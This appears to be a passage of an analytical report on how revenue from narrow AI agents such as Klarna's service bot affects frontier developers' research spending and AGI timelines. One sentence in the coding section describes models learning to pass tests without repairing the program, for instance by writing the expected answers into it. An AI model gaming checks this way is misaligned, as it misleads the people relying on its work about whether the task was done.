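There is less sign that checks on agents are loosening in other work. A 2026 survey by the software company Dynatrace, cited in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), found that people verified 69% of agents' decisions in large enterprises, and that about half of agent projects were still trials. A single survey cannot show a trend, but 69% is a high rate of checking for a technology that companies are said to be adopting quickly.

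Companies can also use an agent much more without widening its task. The recruitment firm micro1 uses an agent called Zara to interview job candidates by video. According to *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), the number of interviews Zara conducted each week almost doubled between March and September 2026, with weekly totals ranging from roughly 32,000 to 91,000. Zara adapts its questions to each candidate without a human interviewer, but it only conducts interviews.

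### Klarna's customer-service agent

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, introduced a customer-service agent based on OpenAI's models in early 2024. In its first month the agent handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's service chats, and did as much work as 700 full-time employees, according to OpenAI. Customers resolved their issues in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. The agent was expected to add $40 million to Klarna's profit in 2024.

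Customer Experience Dive reported that Klarna's customer-service cost per transaction fell from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025. Klarna's AI agent launched about a year into that period, so it may not account for the whole fall.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality". Fortune (2025) reported that Klarna was hiring freelance customer-service staff but still described itself as "AI-first". Siemiatkowski wanted customers to always be able to speak to a person. Klarna kept using the AI agent, and the change mainly affected the cases the agent handled badly.

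Siemiatkowski said that by late 2025 the agent was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million. Yet Customer Experience Dive noted that customer service and operations had cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Both can be true because the saving is an estimate of what Klarna would have spent on a larger staff. Klarna's active users had increased by 32% to 114 million, so the quarterly cost per user fell from about 49 cents to 44 cents.

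The quality of the service is harder to judge. Klarna says customers are as satisfied with the agent as with people. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had laid off staff with valuable experience. Both accounts could be true if the agent answered mostly simple questions, since a customer who only wants a new password has little reason to prefer a person.

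Klarna says it saved $60 million with a narrow customer service agent, and it went on to plan a much broader one. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), published in November, announced a personal assistant that shops, handles returns and books restaurants through WhatsApp and iMessage. Klarna had only opened a waiting list, so the announcement is evidence of its ambitions but not yet of a working product.

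### Revenue for vendors, little profit for most customers

Companies that sell agents have a reason to make them more independent. Sierra, a San Francisco start-up that supplies customer-service agents, announced in November 2025 that its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million, less than two years after launch. That figure is the yearly value of current contracts, not profit. Sierra generally charges when an agent resolves a customer's problem, so it earns more if the agent finishes a difficult case than if it hands the case to a person. Even if a client is content with an agent that answers half of its calls, Sierra has a reason to offer one that answers more.

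Most companies that use AI have yet to see much profit from it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey conducted in May and June. Only 37% said that AI had added anything to their organization's profit before interest and tax, about the same share as a year earlier. 6% both attributed at least 5% of that profit to AI and called its value significant. These figures are respondents' own estimates and cover every use of AI, including chatbots.

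Use of agents still grew in large organizations. The share that had moved agents beyond trials rose from 27% to 40% in a year among organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. Large organizations can spread the last-mile cost of each agent over more work. About a fifth of all respondents said that running costs had limited their use of AI.

Satisfaction with profits can't be the usual reason for restricting agents, because most companies have made little or no profit from AI. The few that profit most don't appear to have stopped expanding their use of agents. They were more than three times as likely as others to be using agents beyond trials in most parts of the business. Nearly three-quarters had redesigned their workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the rest. But only 92 respondents were in this group, and the survey data can't establish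 whether wider use raised profits or profitable companies could afford wider use.

### The general models inside narrow agents

Most of the narrow agents that Pan and colleagues examined in detail ran on general models. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and 14 did no further training. The teams found that the models cost little to run compared with the time of the doctors and engineers they helped. Further training took considerable work, and a team might have to repeat it for each new version of the model. Of the five teams that had trained a model further on examples from their own field, four used it alongside an ordinary general model.

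Narrow agents thus bring revenue to the developers of general models, though perhaps not much. If a vendor with $100 million in revenue spent a fifth of it on model use, developers would receive $20 million. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million actions by customers' agents, software engineering accounted for nearly half, while customer service, sales, finance and other business uses each made up no more than a few percent. Counting actions overstates coding's share because coding agents take many small actions, but the sample still suggests that business agents, such as those that handle refunds, account for a modest share of demand for the models.

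Specialised models could divert even that money if they did the work better or more cheaply. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a model it had built from scratch with about half of its training text drawn from finance. OpenAI had released the general model GPT-4 two weeks earlier. When researchers later compared the two on questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%. Bloomberg's data had not made up for the difference in general ability. Specialised training still helped with the narrow, well-defined task of picking out the names of people and companies in financial documents, at which some smaller specialised models did better than GPT-4.

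More recent specialist models usually start from a general model. In April 2025 the start-up OpenPipe took a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it to answer questions by searching a person's email. It answered 96% of the test questions correctly, compared with 90% for o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. A thousand searches cost about $0.85 with the small model and $55 with o3. OpenPipe sold tools for this kind of training, so it had reason to choose a task that suited them.

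That advantage shrank two months later, when OpenAI cut o3's price by 80%, which would have brought the cost of a thousand searches down to about $11. A company that runs 100,000 searches a month would have saved about $5,400 a month by switching to the small model before the cut, and $1,000 after it. If the switch took $30,000 of engineers' time, the company would have recovered the money in less than six months at the old price and in about two and a half years at the new one. As with computer chips, rapid progress in general systems makes buying a specialised one riskier.

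Specialised models remain attractive where volume is high, answers must come quickly or data cannot leave the company. One team studied by Pan and colleagues trained its own model for maintaining computer systems because the workload was large and the company already owned the chips. Such a company may pay nothing to a frontier developer. If it starts from a free open model, it may pay nothing to that model's developer either, so demand for narrow agents doesn't always fund general research.

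### A test of generalist and specialist agents

A company must also decide whether to give one agent all its tools or divide them among several. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated market in which agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that took the previous step, and the agent that completes the task collects a reward. An agent therefore makes money if it leaves the work in a state that another agent will pay to continue from. Each agent also pays rent. The system deletes agents that go bankrupt and makes altered copies of rich ones.

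In the financial version, agents answered questions about companies' official filings. Each specialist had one of four tools, while a single generalist had all four. After 30 training tasks, the specialists together scored 60% and the generalist scored 45%. The researchers then added a generalist of this kind to the market. Its copies multiplied briefly after about a dozen tasks, but soon only one was left, while the groups specialising in company filings and web searches each grew to between five and eight agents. Qi and colleagues explain that specialists developed precise instructions for one kind of work, while the generalist collected broad instructions that were less useful at any particular step.

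This is weak evidence against general models, because every agent in the market ran on the same general model. The agents differed only in their instructions and tools, and training never changed the model. The generalist agent also survived. The experiment used only one set of financial questions, and the specialists' advantage varied, since their average score in a related set of runs was 52.5%.

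A second test in the same paper separates the two effects better. The task was to arrange calculations on an AI chip so that they used little energy and time. A program built for the problem scored 80.2, where lower is better, a general model working as a single agent scored 43.1, and a group of specialist agents running on that model scored 39.3. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from using the general model, and the rest came from dividing the work. A company could reasonably conclude that it should run many narrow agents on one general model.

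### Enough autonomy, or not enough trust

Better models should lead companies to loosen their limits on agents if distrust is the reason for those limits, but should change little if limited autonomy already gives companies what they want.

Developers' accounts suggest that companies limit agents' tasks mainly because they don't trust agents to work reliably. When Pan and colleagues asked about the biggest challenge in building agents, 38% of respondents chose technical performance, including reliability, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Even a small error rate matters when a task has many steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes has about a 60% chance of completing ten steps without an error. At 99% per step, it could complete 50 steps with about the same chance of success. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026)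 similarly attributes companies' caution to models that are not yet reliable enough to work alone for long.

But reliability is only part of the explanation. Anthropic concludes that models can already handle more independence than users give them. Part of its evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. Johnston and colleagues found that 29% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents simultaneously at some point in a week, while about two-thirds of users at other organizations never ran more than one at a time. OpenAI's staff knew the product well, had no limits on use and received training. Many other companies haven't yet set up the supervision they need. In a Deloitte survey cited in *Context Engineering* (2026), about 75% of companies planned to use agents within two years, but only 21% had mature governance for them.

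Pan and colleagues think that human review may remain a deliberate design choice even after agents improve. That is plausible for medical decisions or large payments, where a company wants a person to answer for the result. It is less plausible for coding, because programmers can check an agent's work quickly with automated tests. They are also the users who have most clearly given agents larger tasks and more freedom, which they would have had little reason to do if limited autonomy had been enough for them.

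Distrust therefore better explains most approval steps, which should become less common as agents improve and companies learn to check them. Limits on the range of tasks may last longer, because a shop that trusts its refund agent completely still has no reason to let it negotiate leases. The shop can set up a second agent for that on the same model.

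## What AI developers do with the money from products

When a shop pays for refund agents, part of the money usually reaches the developer of the general model the agents run on. That developer could cut its research, keep selling its current model and collect the profit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes closest to having this choice because its sales began to cover its operating costs in 2026.

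### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article on the prospectus. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter. *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that by the end of October the company was selling at a rate of about $81 billion a year.

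Profit came much later than revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Its first operating profit, $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, was slightly smaller than its first-quarter operating loss. Anthropic reported a net loss of about $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge that involved no cash payment, according to Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). For example, if an investor holds a note that converts into $10 million of shares, and those shares rise to $30 million, the company records a $20 million loss without paying anyone.

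Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its computing expense per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. That ratio would fall if the company were cutting back on research, but also if sales grew faster than a growing research budget. Quarterly spending on computing rose about sixfold over the same period, from roughly $0.9 billion to $5.6 billion. Some of that computing served customers, so the increase overstates the growth in research.

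Anthropic's contracts are better evidence of its intentions. As of September, it had agreed to buy $518 billion of computing power over the next decade and had to pay for most of it whether or not it used it. By November, its commitments had reached nearly $900 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year, more than its annual revenue at October's rate, so Anthropic can't rely on its present sales. It could in principle meet these commitments by selling a vast amount of narrow work, so the contracts commit it more firmly to growth than to building general systems.

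Customers have paid for little of this so far. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half, while investors and lenders supplied $110.8 billion. At the end of June it still held $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised. Sales thus nearly covered Anthropic's running costs, and most of the investors' money was unspent, meant for future computing bills. In November Anthropic and some of its shareholders sold about $81 billion of shares, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), but Anthropic receives only the money from the shares it sold itself.

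Investors paid so much because sales had grown so fast, which makes this a clear case of product income attracting capital for broader work. But some investors had another motive. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, which all make chips or sell computing power, were among those lined up for a separate $26 billion investment. They gain from every large model Anthropic trains, even if their shares in it do poorly.

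Anthropic warned investors about investments that "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (quoted in Collins, 2026, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. The new shareholders could not easily replace this plan with one for higher dividends. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Whether Anthropic continues with the plan therefore depends largely on its founders, who started the company to build advanced AI.

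### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI cannot yet stop and collect a profit. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
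|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | About $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of about $1.8 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Investors' money, November 2026 | Share sale of about $81 billion, partly for existing holders | Raising $30 billion |

The revenue figures are not fully comparable. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that Anthropic counts sales through partners such as cloud companies in full, while OpenAI does not. Each company also decides what to leave out of its adjusted result.

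Losses of this size could come from charging customers too little as well as from research. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training and $2 billion on computing for customers. Its revenue that year was about $3.7 billion, less than the estimated cost of computing for research and training alone. OpenAI has far more users now, so serving them may take a larger share of its computing spending.

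If OpenAI's losses continued at the third-quarter rate, $30 billion would cover them for about eight months. OpenAI has to keep persuading investors that something much more valuable than today's ChatGPT is coming. Aurora's freight business is in a similar position on a far smaller scale, so neither company can show whether profit makes developers content with the products they have. Anthropic is a better test, but it had been profitable for only a couple of quarters when it signed its largest contracts.

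### Why coding differs from other narrow markets

Coding was the first kind of office work that businesses paid AI agents to do on a large scale. Early in 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year out of about $14 billion for the whole company, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That is roughly 18%, and the full share from coding must be higher, because other companies build coding tools on Claude and pay for the model directly. OpenAI depends less on coding, since ChatGPT subscriptions supplied most of its revenue in 2025, but it has made Codex one of its main products.

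PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note, treats this dependence as a risk to Anthropic if demand for coding levels off. Anthropic has reduced the risk by broadening the product. It released Claude Code in February 2025 and Claude Cowork in January 2026. Cowork reads files, moves between programs and carries out office tasks for people who don't write code. In September Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat assistant. Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) describes these steps.

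Anthropic widened Claude Code, its most successful narrow product, into Cowork within a year, while demand for Claude Code was still growing quickly. Cowork gained users faster than Claude Code had at the same age. But business users who don't code spend less per person, under $75 a month on average, so it takes more than 110 of them to bring in $100,000 a year. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September.

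Coding suits AI partly because a computer can check much of the work. To train a model, a developer might give it a faulty program and a set of tests that a correct version would pass. The model tries hundreds of repairs, a computer runs the tests on each one, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to successful attempts. A developer has no comparable way to grade hundreds of marketing plans. A known weakness of the method is that a model can learn to pass the tests without repairing the program, for instance by writing the expected answers into it.

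AI developers also use their own coding products heavily, because AI research is done largely in code. PitchBook reported in June that Anthropic merged more than 80% of its production code through Claude and that its engineers shipped eight times as much code a day as they did from 2021 to 2024. By October, Claude was writing 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Unlike Caterpillar's haul trucks, which don't help its engineers design the next truck, a better coding agent helps Anthropic's engineers build the next model.

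Producing eight times as much code speeds up research by less than eight times, because researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for chips to run them and interpret the results. If coding takes 40% of their time and an agent makes it eight times faster, the same project takes 65% as long, a speed-up of about 1.5 times.

OpenAI published a more direct measure in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, so these rates don't apply to research as a whole. The rates could also understate the improvement if researchers gave the agents harder tasks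 in October than in March.

The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $550,000 over 230 working days. Running the models costs OpenAI less than the list price, but it could have sold some of that capacity, and it was losing more than $10 billion a quarter. OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Given that goal, its spending on a better coding product also funds general research.

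### Computing power and staff moved toward products

Products sometimes take resources from research, since a chip serving customers can't run an experiment at the same time. When ChatGPT's new image generator became a craze in the spring of 2025, OpenAI had to borrow computing power from its researchers to keep up with demand, according to Sam Altman, its chief executive.

Whether moving computing power from research to a product slows research depends on how much new computing power the product's success pays for. A developer with 100 units of computing power might use 70 for research. If a popular product forces it to move 20 of those to customers, research has 50 left. If the product's success then lets the developer raise the money for 300 units, and it keeps the same even split, research has 150 units the following year. Research's share has fallen from 70% to 50%, but its computing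 power has more than doubled. A fall in research's share is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown at a company growing this fast.

OpenAI has also cut or delayed narrower products in favour of more general ones. In December 2025, after Google released a strong rival model, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, which delayed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video app, as it focused on coding and business customers. Specialised products need the same chips as the main model, and in these cases competition from rivals led OpenAI to give them lower priority.

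Improving ChatGPT is different from doing long-term research. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's emphasis on ChatGPT had led several senior staff to leave. One of them, Jerry Tworek, had led work on reasoning models and said he wanted to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI. Mark Chen, the company's head of research, disputed the account and said that long-term research still received most of its computing power and investment. Both may be right, because a laboratory can spend most of its budget on research while giving less support to ideas that would take years to reach a product.

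Developers can also direct the training itself toward paid work. In 2025 OpenAI hired more than 100 former investment bankers to help teach its models to build spreadsheets for valuing companies. OpenAI would have spent general research money on a narrow skill if the training improved only those spreadsheets, but the work would have contributed to a more general system if it also taught the model to handle long, exact calculations elsewhere. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that current models generalize dramatically worse than people do. If he is right, a developer could train one model on hundreds of paid tasks without getting much closer to a system that can learn any task.

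Such a model might still be very profitable, and this is probably the most likely way for product income to slow general research at a frontier developer. The slowdown could happen without any announcement, because researchers would keep adding skills that customers wanted, and revenue and test scores would keep rising. Evidence of it would come from the model's performance on kinds of work that the developer did not train it for.

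### Companies that stopped training frontier models

Several companies did give up the attempt to build the most capable general models, and their reasons resemble GM's more than Caterpillar's.

Inflection, a California start-up, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and made a friendly chatbot called Pi, which had about a million daily users but brought in very little money. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, its chief executive, and most of the staff, and paid about $650 million, mainly for the right to use Inflection's models. What remained of the company turned to selling AI to businesses. Its new chief executive, Sean White, later said that it was no longer competing to build the next generation of models.

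Adept wanted to build a general model that could operate any computer program. Amazon hired its chief executive and much of the team in June 2024. Adept said that pursuing both a general model and a product would have meant spending much of its attention on raising money for the model, and it chose the product. Two months later, Google hired the founders of Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, in a deal reported at $2.7 billion. Character.AI said it would use other developers' models more. It had about 20 million monthly users in 2025. Its new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told Wired that the company had dropped its founders' aspiration to build AGI.

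Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI, one of China's best-funded model developers, shifted its focus to smaller models and applications in January 2025. Lee said that only the largest technology companies could afford to keep training the biggest models. Part of his team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. 01.AI was soon selling business services built on the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese rival that gives its models away.

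None of the four had a narrow product so profitable that the company lost interest in building general models. Character.AI comes closest, since it kept a popular product, but its revenue of about $30 million a year in mid-2025 would not have paid for a single frontier model. The companies stopped training their own models because training costs grew faster than the money they could raise. Stopping was then less painful, as they could stay in business by renting or downloading good general models from others.

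The departures affected the field less than their number suggests. Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, went on to help lead Google's work on Gemini. Suleyman started a team at Microsoft in 2025 to pursue what he called humanist superintelligence. In both cases the researchers left a company with one product for a richer one with a general goal. The field did lose some independent attempts, and perhaps some unusual designs.

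### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever, by contrast, planned to sell nothing until he had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He and Jan Leike had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under control. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. The following month, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders argued that selling no earlier products would protect both safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure.

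Investors gave the company $1 billion in 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. This is good evidence that a developer can raise money for general research without any product income. It is weaker evidence that many could, because Sutskever had helped create AlexNet and lead OpenAI's research, and few founders have such a record. The sum is also small compared with the $110.8 billion that Anthropic raised in six months because of its sales.

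Sutskever told Patel that larger companies use much of their computing power to serve customers, and that they need salespeople, engineers and researchers to work on product features. He argued that what they have left for research is much closer than it looks to what his company, Safe Superintelligence, has. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 supports him only in part. It puts OpenAI's computing bill at $7 billion, with $2 billion spent on serving customers. The other $5 billion went to research, which is more than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total by the time he spoke. Some of that research was on product features, but they would have to account for a large part of the spending to close the gap between the two companies.

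He had also become less sure about releasing nothing. In the same interview, he said there was value in letting people experience powerful AI gradually, and that the company might change its plan if the work took a long time. A company with no customers isn't distracted by them, but it also learns nothing from them and depends entirely on its investors' willingness to wait.

### Whether a leader can afford to stop

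Anthropic gives a reason for a profitable developer to keep improving its AI. According to Mowshowitz, its prospectus states that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed in using AI to improve AI. Its recent sales make this plausible. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 but grew by 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to the poor reception of some Claude models while OpenAI's Astra impressed users. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmark tests shrinks by half within six to twelve months, but notes that the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer, so a developer that stopped training would probably lose new customers first and established ones more slowly.

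Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a stronger version of the argument for AGI. Two players, which may be countries or companies, each decide whether to deploy AGI first. Going first costs an investment I. With probability π the system is safe and creates value V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D, whoever caused it. The expected payoffs are:

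Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term with D is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), and the size of the catastrophe does not affect that threshold.

With an investment of $20 billion, an 80% chance of safety, a catastrophe that costs each player $1 trillion, and a winner that takes everything, leading is better than following once AGI is worth more than $25 billion. But the leader can expect to come out ahead only if AGI is worth more than $275 billion. At a value of $100 billion, the leader expects to lose $140 billion and the follower $200 billion, so each would rather lead, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of the catastrophe widens this range, because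 the upper threshold rises to $525 billion while the lower one stays at $25 billion.

A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If it estimates its own chance of safety at 80% and the rival's at 70%, going first reduces the expected cost of a catastrophe by $100 billion, which alone is five times the investment.

These results depend on strong assumptions, most importantly that the rival will deploy if the player waits. Tan assumes the race is already under way, and so compares leading with following but leaves out the case in which both hold back. In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, the race has not yet begun, and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. The two models therefore differ less in their incentives than in whether the players can still agree to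 hold back.

Tan also assumes that the follower gets close to nothing, which isn't true in the market for today's models. In the third quarter OpenAI earned about 37% of the two companies' combined revenue, though they account for revenue differently. If AGI's value were divided the same way, the threshold for going first in the example would rise from $25 billion to $96 billion. If the follower could expect 48%, the range in which players deploy at a loss would vanish. Tan expects AGI to be different because the first to have it could dominate everyone else. That prediction may be right, but nobody has deployed AGI, and the sales figures for today's models can't confirm it.

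A third assumption is that the catastrophe harms both players equally. Smaller accidents often hurt one company more than the other, as when Waymo kept driving after Cruise's accident. Harm that falls on the company responsible does not cancel out, so it makes waiting more attractive. Tan therefore proposes liability for whoever deploys an unsafe system, along with agreements to share the winner's gains. But no court could collect damages after a catastrophe large enough to destroy the courts, so liability would have to deter the developer beforehand.

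The model is also about deploying AGI, but a developer with a profitable product makes many smaller decisions about how much to spend on the next model. It could slow down a little without losing everything to a rival. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as ruling out most kinds of slowing unless the rest of the industry joins in, yet in November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for other developers to slow down. It would not have done that if it believed any pause would make it lose the race.

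## Effects on when AGI arrives

The delay caused by a slowdown in research depends on how fast research would otherwise have grown. Suppose a developer's computing power for research grows fourfold a year, and the developer permanently moves half of it to serving customers. The rest still grows fourfold a year, so it returns to the old level within six months and reaches every later level half a year late. The delay in years is ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5, where the 2 stands for the halving and the 4 for annual growth. Moving only a tenth of the computing power would cause a delay of about four weeks. If product income doubles the research budget instead, the developer gains half a year.

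A lasting change in the growth rate matters far more. Suppose AGI requires 4,096 times as much research computing as the developer has now. If that computing grows fourfold each year, AGI is six years away.

| Change | Years until AGI |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| Half of research computing diverted once | 6.5 |
| Research computing doubled once | 5.5 |
| Growth falls to threefold a year | 7.6 |
| Growth falls to twofold a year | 12.0 |
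| Growth rises to fivefold a year | 5.2 |

If AGI were 12 years away instead of six, diverting half would still delay it by half a year, but a fall to threefold growth would delay it by more than three years.

Selling a product can reduce the share of a developer's computing power that goes to research while making its total computing power grow faster. Suppose two developers start with equal computing power. One sells nothing and triples its computing power each year. The other uses half its computing power to serve customers, but the income lets it quadruple its total each year. The second developer's research computing power catches up with the first's after 2.4 years. In this example, products delay AGI if it is two years away but bring it forward if it is five years away.

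Nobody can sustain fourfold annual growth by spending alone, since a $5 billion budget would pass $5 trillion after five years. Cheaper chips supply part of the growth, but someone has to pay for the rest, and forecasters have made very different assumptions about when people will be willing to do so.

### Forecasts that link income to investment

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a forecast in which spending follows a fixed schedule. The cost of the largest training run doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 1% of American GDP, then grows at 3% a year. Chips and algorithms also improve at set rates. The schedule does not depend on revenue, so a disappointing product would not change the forecast unless Cotra revised the schedule by hand.

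The schedule proved slow. It allowed for a rise of about 40% between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing, including computing for customers, rose about sixfold over the same period.

In the model in Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), governments and large companies "wake up" to what AI could earn once it can automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earn for doing them. Spending on the largest training run then grows about 2.6-fold a year as developers claim a larger share of the world's chips. Growth later slows to about 25% a year because chip factories become the limit. Davidson based that rate on evidence such as wartime munitions output and the time it takes to build a chip factory, and described such estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

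Davidson's best guess is that automating all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as automating 20% of them. At Cotra's initial growth rates, developers would need 11 years to achieve that increase. Davidson's model gives a median of three years, according to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Rising investment accounts for part of the difference, and AI's help with research accounts for much of the rest.

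Davidson did not calculate the profits that firms expect. Poor revenue could postpone the wake-up, but nothing in the model makes investors withdraw after it has happened. Oddly, making the hardest tasks a thousand times harder, while leaving the 20% mark where it was, brings the wake-up forward by about two and a half years. This happens because the formula spreads out the difficulty of all tasks together, which makes the easiest ones easier.

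Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates investment instead of setting it in advance. Spending on chips and research produces effective compute, which automates tasks and raises economic output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest and how to divide computing power between training better models and running existing ones. The planner tries to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, so it weighs the benefits of giving customers more computing power against the benefits of using that power for training.

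In the basic version, the planner knows from the start how much computing power it will take to automate every task. An optional setting adds uncertainty. For example, the planner might see a 40% chance that AI can eventually automate everything, a 30% chance that it stalls at 30% of tasks, and a 30% chance that it stalls at 60%. Once AI has automated 35% of tasks, the planner can rule out the lower stall, and the chance of full automation rises to 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%. Early automation therefore encourages investment even apart from the money it brings in. Fear of a stall reduces or delays spending.

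| Forecast | What sets spending | Effect of disappointing revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | A fixed schedule | None |
| Davidson, 2023 | Faster growth after a wake-up | Can delay the wake-up, but not reverse it |
| *GATE*, basic version | A planner who knows the future | None, because nothing surprises the planner |
| *GATE*, with doubt | A planner who learns from results | Lower or later investment |

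In Epoch AI's *GATE* model, full automation is always the true outcome, even when the user turns on investor doubt. Users can therefore study investors who hesitate, but not a technology that fails permanently, as expert systems did. *GATE* also leaves out competing companies, so it can't show a firm settling for a profitable narrow product.

Davidson's and Epoch AI's models both place tasks on a single scale of difficulty and assume that more computing power automates harder ones. They therefore build in the result that income from easy tasks helps pay for automating hard ones. They leave out the possibility that customers decide they have enough automation, or that developers commit to a method that cannot go further. The models are useful for estimating how strong reinvestment could be, but they can't establish that it outweighs the effects they omit.

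Temporarily poor sales can also delay AGI. If they cut the annual growth of research computing from fourfold to twofold for two years, the developer would have a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had. Even if fourfold growth then resumed, AGI would arrive a year late.

### The argument that the outside world sets the pace

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower process. They call AI a "normal technology", but explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they don't mean it is mundane or predictable. Narayanan defended their view against Cotra in a published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025).

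Narayanan argues that an AI agent has to learn many unusual cases while doing real work inside organizations. Developers must wait for those cases to occur, and customers may not want to be test subjects while the agent still makes mistakes. A research report with a few errors can still be useful, but an agent that buys the wrong plane ticket has spent the customer's money. If Narayanan is right, narrow deployments are more a way to collect the experience general AI needs than a diversion from building it.

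Cotra replied that skills might transfer from work that is easy to practise. After ten million attempts at video games, for instance, a model might need only 10,000 examples of a lawyer's long tasks instead of ten million. If a company could collect 1,000 such examples a day, collecting 10,000 would take ten days and collecting ten million would take 27 years. Cotra also suspected that models lack only one or two key abilities, such as noticing their own errors and learning from few examples. Developers who gave models those abilities might not have to improve reliability separately for each job.

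Cotra also thought that developers were doing just enough product work to keep investors interested while pursuing AGI. Narayanan agreed that this was their strategy, but thought they had been forced to put much more into products than they had hoped.

Narayanan also expects adoption to be gradual, whatever happens inside AI companies, with the largest effects spread over decades. He could be right about this even if he is wrong about how models learn. Cotra pointed out that the most cautious employers determine when AI replaces the last job, whereas AGI's first dramatic effects could come from a single company that uses AI mainly to improve AI.

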